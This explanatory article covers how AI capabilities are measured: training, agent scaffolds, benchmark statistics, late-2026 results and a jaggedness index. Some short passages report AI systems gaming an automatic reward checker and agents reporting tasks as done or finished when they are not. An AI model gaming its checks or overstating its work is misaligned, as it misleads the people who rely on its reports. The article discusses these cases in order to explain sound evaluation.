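# What AI systems are good at, and how to define their capabilities in practical terms

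## The words used to describe what an AI system can do

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who buy or regulate it, usually describe its abilities in sentences such as "this model can write software". Here, "model" means a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. The sentence could mean at least four things: that the model has written a working program once, that it usually does so, that it could do so with the right tools, or that it can replace a programmer. These claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

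One working program is enough to support the weakest claim, that a model can write programs. Saying that it usually can requires a success rate over many tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives such rates from tests of the most advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% in mid-2025. Someone who saw one of the 2025 successes could truthfully say that the model had done an hour's worth of an expert's programming, but anyone who planned to give it such tasks regularly had to expect failure on up to six in ten of them.

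What an AI system can do also depends on its tools. The UK AI Security Institute studied this using SWE-bench, a public test whose tasks come from real problems in open-source software projects. It compared the strongest model in a bare set-up with the strongest model inside the best software that outside developers had written around it. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since shrunk, and the institute could not determine why.

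To say that an AI system can replace a programmer is to make a claim about a whole job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, judged that AI systems could finish a variety of software tasks with limited oversight, but could not yet manage the range of complex tasks and the long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. Its evidence dates from before December 2025, so this judgment needs checking against newer systems. A success rate on hour-long tasks would not be enough to show whether a system could replace a programmer.

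### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples.

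This stage produces a base model, which is odd to talk to. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on the later stages of training, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and replies with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy. In the text it learned from, one quiz question usually follows another. The model may well have the fact in its weights, but it hasn't yet learned to respond to questions by answering them.

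Developers instil that habit in post-training, usually starting with imitation. The model sees instructions paired with good responses, and training raises the probability of the tokens in those responses. The model learns the form of a good response well but learns judgement poorly. Verma trained a model on thousands of records of experts using a search engine. The experts often found the results thin and searched again, but the trained model wrote a tidy query, got mediocre results and answered without searching again.

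The later step is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. The score can come from people's preferences, often through a second network that predicts which of two answers people would like better. This is how developers made chat assistants helpful and polite. A program can also produce the score by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or by running tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call a task that can be scored this way a verifiable task. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers preferred this method to human feedback because every prompt in their training data had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need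 a separate reward model whose errors might obscure the training signal.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, and less from making models larger. Much of that extra computation goes into a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer.

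A program that checks answers is hard to sway with pleasing answers, but it can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Another of his measurements shows the difference between solving a problem "once" and "usually". Training by reward raised the model's accuracy on its first attempt by about two percentage points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. The model became slightly more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. These were small models trained on a small budget, so the numbers may not carry over to the largest developers' training runs.

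### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To edit a file or search the web, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it input, manages its memory and lets it use tools. Some developers call this a "harness". An agent is a system that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal over many steps.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that the company's programming agent, Codex, runs on. The scaffold puts the user's request into a set of written instructions and passes them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A programming agent might repeat this cycle to open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change the line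 back before the user sees anything.

The quality of the scaffold's design matters most on long tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a setup in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third evaluates the result. The company reports that this setup produced complete applications over sessions of several hours, and that scaffold design had a substantial effect on such work. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but its account is consistent with what the UK AI Security Institute measured on SWE-bench.

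With agents, evaluators also need to distinguish the final message from the outcome. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluation gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which an evaluator can't check by reading only the final message. The guidance also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, the software that assigns the tasks, records the steps and grades the outputs.

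### The same model with and without a calculator

A claim about what AI can do should specify whether it concerns a model or a system. A model is the trained network alone, while a system also includes the scaffold, tools, instructions and filters that people use with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

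How well an AI system multiplies can depend on whether the model has a calculator. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 to multiply whole numbers without tools and to reply with only the number. The model got every product right when both factors were 126 or less, but for 127 × 82 it gave 10314 instead of 10414. If the same model is placed in a scaffold with a calculator, an ordinary program does the arithmetic, and Sato notes that there may then be no size at which errors begin. The model still has to decide to call the calculator, however, so it may skip the call on a small calculation and get it wrong, or it may mishandle the result.

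The weights are identical in both cases. The claim "GPT-5.2 makes mistakes in three-digit multiplication" is true of the model under that instruction, but may be false of a product that contains the model.

Smaller models fail far more often. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models with public weights. The models had no tools and almost no room to write out intermediate steps, and their overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 60.8%. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, solved 26.5% of the problems with two three-digit factors. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is close enough for an estimate but not for an invoice. These results don't measure the leading commercial systems, which Bolton and colleagues note often hand larger calculations to a tool and still make mistakes.

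A report of a test has to describe two things, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. The first is the identity of the system tested, meaning its name, its version and, where known, its architecture and parameters. The second is the operational context, which covers the settings, the tools, the means of access and the budget of text or queries. Philosophers and evaluators also use the term "background conditions" for everything that the evaluator keeps in place around the model during the test.

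### Benchmarks, scores and human baselines

Most claims about capability rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The simplest score is the share of tasks that a system gets right, so a system that solves 360 of 400 tasks scores 90%. That score depends on what the evaluator counts as right. Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion, which is the quality the evaluator cares about, from the metric, which is the formula used to measure it. For a programming task, the criterion might be that the code does what the user asked, and the metric might be that it passes a set of automatic tests. Code can meet one without meeting the other. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that systems often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

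A score is also an estimate, because another 400 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. For a score s on n independent tasks, the standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is about √(s(1 − s)/n). With s = 0.90 and n = 400, it is 1.5 percentage points. If a second system scores 88% on the same benchmark, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. By the usual 95% criterion, the gap would have to exceed 4.3 points for these results to show that the first system is better.

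To judge how good a score of 90% is, evaluators often collect a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who is in the group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for measuring how close AI systems come to general human ability, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, including the same instructions and access to tools. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to compare AI systems with specialists, so it tested people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. These specialists scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions.

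By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the biologists, but still answered only roughly 61% of the questions correctly, so a system can outperform experts without being reliable. For such comparisons, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

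*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models are indistinguishable but still far from that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Saturation is different from reaching human level, because several models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. Saturation is not always bad, because the best models may have mastered the task if the benchmark was a sound test of a well-defined one.

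Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. This gives a ratio R, from which they compute exp(−R²), a value that approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they label high or very high saturation.

The count of 29 depends on a choice in the formula. They use the square root of the number of tasks, rather than the number itself, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark of 400 tasks on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the formula gives 0.96, which is very high saturation. Using the full number of tasks gives 0.44, which they would call moderate. When they recalculated the index with the full number of tasks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label, but the ranking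 from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more robust than the count. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can look saturated when the top models all do equally poorly.

Among the 60 benchmarks studied, those with more tasks tended to be less saturated, and older ones tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much.

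When the leading systems all score near the top of a benchmark, a high score may not help a buyer choose between two of them. A low score from a model tested on its own may be a poor guide to how well the product that contains it works. Anyone who has to rely on an AI system needs to know what such systems do well and badly, what "can" means when a system succeeds only sometimes or only with help, and how an evaluator should word a claim so that someone else can check it.

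## What AI systems do well and badly at the end of 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Five months earlier, the best system on a test of realistic office projects fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. A buyer could learn very little about any particular job from an average of results this far apart.

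The date of each result matters too, because developers replace their systems every few months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, and in early December Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, called it the latest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. Most published results describe older systems, so a poor score from the summer may not reflect what current systems can do.

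### Mathematics with checkable answers

Scores have risen most steeply on difficult mathematics problems with known answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of such problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

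The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. An error in a problem or its answer key can make a model's score too low. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems, so the corrections explain at most a small part of the rise.

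Every FrontierMath problem already had a known answer. In autumn 2026 AI companies and their employees also announced results on unsolved problems, where a correct answer is much harder to recognise. The most important was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis says that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

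Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he developed it with an internal version of Claude. He published it as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

Code that passes Lean's checks may still fail to prove what its author claims, because the author may have stated an easier theorem under a famous name or slipped in an unproved assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, describes how volunteers ruled this out for Alpöge's proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled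 Alpöge's 17 million lines of code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, some written by outside developers in other programming languages, then accepted the proof, and the communities certified it as correct.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published his own check. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked Alpöge's proof of a broader result, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

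Mathematicians will need longer to accept the proof in the usual way. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was excited by the result, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. That is a reason to keep studying the proof, but little reason to doubt the theorem.

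Claude's share of the achievement is harder to judge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* gives Alpöge's account of the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge substituted a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

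The proof is therefore evidence of what an unreleased model can do when used by a professional mathematician, who worked with it for six weeks according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. It doesn't show that someone without his training could have got the same result, and a single success doesn't show how often such attempts work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which may make it easier for people to follow. The certification of 21 November applies to the long version.

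Other mathematical results from the same autumn have less evidence to support them. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but the company warned that the results without them could contain errors, and Engadget noted that confirming the solutions might take time. In September OpenAI had claimed that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, for a fluid under an outside force. Mowshowitz also mentions an Anthropic proof that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, but a single line in a newsletter is not enough to treat the result as verified.

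### Software and AI research

Some of the most detailed figures on AI systems in everyday professional work come from OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which measured how well coding agents did the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers gave them. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

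OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the first report in the series, explains how the company decides that an agent has succeeded. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions by outcome, and counted only tasks for which it could find out what had happened. It sorted the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long a person would have taken. The commentator Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated its method for November, so the September description is only a guide to the later figures.

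Leaving out uncertain cases can make the success rate too high or too low. If agents succeed in 40 of 100 sessions, fail in 40, and have an uncertain outcome in 20, this method gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The September figures also include many sessions counted as successes in which a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for agents working without help, so the two series can't be combined into one trend.

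OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. This effect could be large, because success varies so much by kind of work. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. If the first kind goes from 50% to 70% of the tasks researchers delegate, average success rises from 52% to about 63%, although the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, since people may give better agents harder work.

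The rates below show the variation. Three come from OpenAI's announcement. The others come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Communication and analysis are broad categories that may overlap with some of the narrower tasks.

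| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

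The high rate for technical questions fits a change that OpenAI had noticed by September. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The low rate for inference code is more surprising, since developers built these agents for programming.

A success rate of 46% is too low for anyone who wants to delegate a task without supervising it. Naam used the companies' data to estimate how short a task must be for agents to succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, much less than forecasters had expected from benchmarks of task length. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, so that figure depends partly on his assumptions.

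None of these rates comes with a human score for comparison. A colleague given the same vague request might fail too, and the estimated human time only shows how long the job takes someone who succeeds. The closest thing to a comparison is a small internal poll, described by Infobae, in which OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with the newest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. An assistant can evidently be worth having even if it fails at half of its longer tasks, as long as it is fast and its failures are easy to notice.

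Agents' mistakes aren't always easy to notice. TechRadar reports that work agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, and that agents remain weak at planning experiments and producing reliable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

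Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The judges had also worked on the same questions, which may have made them hard to satisfy, though it also equipped them to spot weak arguments. The case studies supplement OpenAI's figures with an example of agents completing the programming in a research project without producing research that specialists would accept.

### Long office projects

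In much office work, as in research, nobody writes down everything that a good result must contain. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built its benchmark AA-Briefcase to test how AI systems handle this difficulty. Each of the 91 tasks belongs to a project lasting several weeks, and the system has to work from thousands of files, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Scoring uses a rubric, a list of criteria the finished work should meet.

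The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports the June 2026 results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5.

The 3% is so low largely because the scoring rule requires a system to meet every criterion. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a system has an 84% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time (0.84^20). So a system could do most of what a client asked for and still fail almost every task. Requiring every criterion makes sense for a document that goes straight to a regulator, but the share of criteria met is a better guide if a colleague will revise the draft.

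Models also differ in the kinds of error they make. Weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable work, which a manager would notice at once. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that can be found only by combining several sources. To find such an omission, the manager may have to reread the sources, which reduces the time the system saves.

AA-Briefcase can't show how far these systems fall short of office workers unless people attempt the same tasks under the same rule, because experienced staff also overlook things when they have thousands of files to read. Developers have released several stronger models since June, so the 3% score from that month may no longer be current.

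### Images and everyday questions

AI models are much worse than people at reading clocks with hands, which most adults find easy. The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading such clocks from images, while people scored 90.1%. This is one of the few cases in which people and models have done the same task.

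The result is older than the autumn's mathematics results, and models have since improved at simple questions. In November Google introduced a benchmark of such questions in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The benchmark has 544 elementary prompts with text and images, covering 20 basic abilities. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter in each word. Google said frontier models had made significant progress on these questions over the previous six months.

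Humanity's First Exam measures whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. This is a stricter standard than solving it once, and it is often the one that matters for easy questions. For example, someone who relies on an assistant to sort thousands of photographs will care how often it gets one wrong. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so it evidently expects the public to find more.

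### Judgement without quick feedback

In some work, even an expert can't tell quickly whether the result is good. A researcher who picks a direction may learn only months later whether it was worth pursuing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included tasks that call for this kind of judgement in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

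In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such an absolute claim is worth checking against METR's own wording before repeating it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

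The two tasks test different skills. To design an evaluation, a model has to come up with something new that specialists would want to use, whereas to score an argument it only has to judge the quality of someone else's work. Weak results on both suggest that the difficulty extends beyond producing new ideas, though two tasks are too few to establish this. Newsroom America also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

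OpenAI's researchers describe a similar limit in their own work. The company asked them for its November report where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. Pre-training researchers attributed every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea had been their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

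These are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions better than a program's, but the ideas they describe did make it into finished models. The change between September and November involved only a few people in one area, but it shows that the limit may be moving. One of the researchers had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.

Opinions differ on how well AI systems write, and there is no agreed test of prose quality to settle the question. Mowshowitz considers them remarkably bad at it, while Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls Google's Gemini Neon great at writing. Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has tried to get models to write in the style of classic detective fiction. She gives a model the events leading up to a scene in an obscure novel, and finds that it writes better when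 asked to predict the scene than when asked to write it. A model's first attempt at a story may therefore not be the best it can produce.

### Where the results agree and where they don't

In most of these cases, AI systems did best when the task was clearly defined and someone could check the result. They did worse when they had to work out what the task required or judge for themselves whether the result was good enough. One likely reason is that developers can train models by rewarding results that pass automatic checks. The same difference appears within single projects. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents finished the engineering, but not well enough to make the research acceptable.

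Differences in scoring and human help exaggerate this contrast. A FrontierMath problem needs one correct answer, while an AA-Briefcase task counts as complete only if the system meets every criterion. Alpöge guided Claude for weeks, whereas OpenAI's November figures exclude human help. If a skilled manager had guided Claude Fable 5 through the office projects for weeks, it would probably have completed more than 3% of them.

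Clock reading is an exception to the pattern. The task is clear and the answer is easy to check, yet the best model in the AI Index got only about half of the clocks right. The multiplication errors that Sato found in GPT-5.2 are another exception, because any calculator can check a product. A model can do badly on an easily checked task if it has difficulty reading the image or carrying out the steps.

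How long a task takes people is no better a guide to these extremes. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, while a person can read a clock in seconds. Alpöge and Claude could also check their work as they went, because Lean can flag a faulty step long before a proof is complete. Long office projects rarely have such a check, so an early misunderstanding can go unnoticed until someone reads the final document.

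OpenAI's figures contain the most awkward exception. Automatic tests can check code for running models, but agents succeeded on only 25% of those tasks. They succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, even though no program can fully check whether a message is clear. This may be because messages are usually short and self-contained, whereas new code has to fit into a large system that the agent only partly knows. Researchers may also give agents easy messages to write and difficult code to fix. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to compare tasks that differ in only one of these respects.

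## How uneven ability is measured and what explains it

Researchers noticed long before language models that machines can do well at tasks people find hard and still fail at ones people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes relatively little computation, while low-level perception takes a great deal. Computers of the time played good draughts but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but had produced abstract reasoning only recently. Skills that feel effortless to people may therefore be among the hardest to build into a machine.

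Moravec's paradox fits the errors current models make when reading clock faces. It explains less about text-only work, where a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks much the same to the person assigning it.

### The consultants and the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured the harm this second kind of unevenness can cause. They released the study as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

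Some of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, which were part of developing and marketing a new product. Others had to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail. Solving it required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that, on the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than consultants without it. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60.0% of one GPT-4 group and 70.6% of the other. Access to the model lowered the share of correct answers by about 19 percentage points on average.

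The researchers chose the business case because they expected GPT-4, which is now long out of date, to fail on it, so the 19-point loss doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks. It does show that many of them couldn't tell when to ignore the model, since otherwise they would have done about as well as the group without it. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that the edge of the model's ability, which the researchers called a "jagged technological frontier", was not obvious.

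The following year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called uneven performance across tasks "jagged intelligence". Gans (2026) credits him with the phrase in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Both phrases caught on, but neither came with a way to measure how jagged a particular model is.

### A number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a measure in January 2026. For each task, they compare the model's score x with the scores of a group of people. If those people's scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the model's standardised score is z = (x − μ)/σ. A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average.

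On some tasks a machine is so far ahead of people that its scores there would outweigh all its others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip z at a limit C, so that any score above C counts as C and any score below −C counts as −C. They suggest C = 3, which is close to the 99.9th percentile of people if human scores follow a normal distribution. The clipped scores, written z′, make up the model's jaggedness profile.

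The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that profile. For N tasks whose clipped scores have the mean m,

J = √((1/N) × Σ(z′ − m)²).

J lies between 0 and C. A model has a J of 0 whether it is two standard deviations worse than people at everything or two standard deviations better. J therefore measures only how much a model's lead or deficit varies from task to task, not how able the model is.

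Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People averaged 6.24 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so its z is −1.02.

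With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores, or 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was 0.91. By this measure, Google's models became smoother by 0.60, because the newer one improved far more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues use these figures to illustrate the method and don't claim to have measured either model's overall jaggedness.

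The result is fragile. Adding a single task to the list could change it if both models scored one or two standard deviations below people on that task.

| Tasks in the profile | J, Gemini 2.5 Pro | J, Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1 | 1.50 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| The same, plus a task where both have z = −1 | 1.41 | 1.35 | −0.07 |
| The same, plus a task where both have z = −2 | 1.70 | 1.76 | +0.06 |

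If both models score z = −1 on a third task, nearly all of the smoothing disappears. If they score z = −2, the newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, has a slightly higher J than the old one, even though it is better at mathematics and puzzles and no worse at the third task. Its gains widened the gap between those two scores and the unchanged third. A developer could make J fall or rise between two versions by leaving out or including tasks on which the models had made no progress.

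The tests' maximum scores also affect J. No one can score above 15 on AIME or 100% on ARC-AGI-1, so the highest possible z-scores are 2.50 and 1.57, respectively. A model that answered everything correctly would have a J of 0.47. It would count as less than perfectly smooth only because the average human score is more standard deviations below the maximum on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much. The example compares the models with an expert group for mathematics, since students have to qualify for AIME, and with a more general group for the puzzles. If the mathematics comparison used ordinary adults instead, both Gemini models would probably reach the limit of 3. J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one, even though neither model's abilities had changed.

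Clipping hides differences in ability above the limit. Once a model reaches the limit on every task, J is 0, even if the model is slightly better than the best people at one task and thousands of times faster and more accurate at another. Those hidden differences may be what matters to someone worried about a sudden jump in one dangerous skill. It is safer to publish the whole profile, name the human group for each task, and treat J as a rough summary.

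### Which tasks belong on the list

J depends heavily on the list of tasks, so an evaluator needs a reason for choosing one list over another. Morris and colleagues describe three ways to make such a list.

An evaluator can start from a list of cognitive abilities such as reasoning, memory and world knowledge. Psychologists' theories of human intelligence supply ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to show in a single chart. The weakness of this approach is that the tests may lack construct validity, meaning they may not measure the abilities they are said to measure. A memory test designed for people, for example, may not predict whether a model will keep track of a client's instructions over a long project. A list drawn from human psychology may also omit abilities that people don't have.

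A list of practical skills, such as coding or writing, is easier for a buyer to interpret, but there are too many skills for evaluators to test them all. The American occupational database O*NET lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. Testing only a selection allows the same kind of manipulation as the third task in the table. Skills and jobs also change, partly because of AI.

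The evaluator can instead look at deployed impacts, meaning the tasks that people and companies use AI systems for. Policymakers may find this list of tasks the most relevant, but it is always out of date. People tend not to give a model tasks they believe it can't do, so the list is likely to leave out some of the model's worst weaknesses and make its abilities look more even than they are.

A more basic objection, which none of these lists addresses, is that jaggedness describes only how a system's abilities differ from those of humans. People's abilities are uneven too. Most people can recognise a friend's face instantly but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody calls a calculator jagged because it can't recognise faces. Under the definition used by Morris and colleagues, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the average person is not jagged at all,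 and they accept that the concept is inherently anthropocentric.

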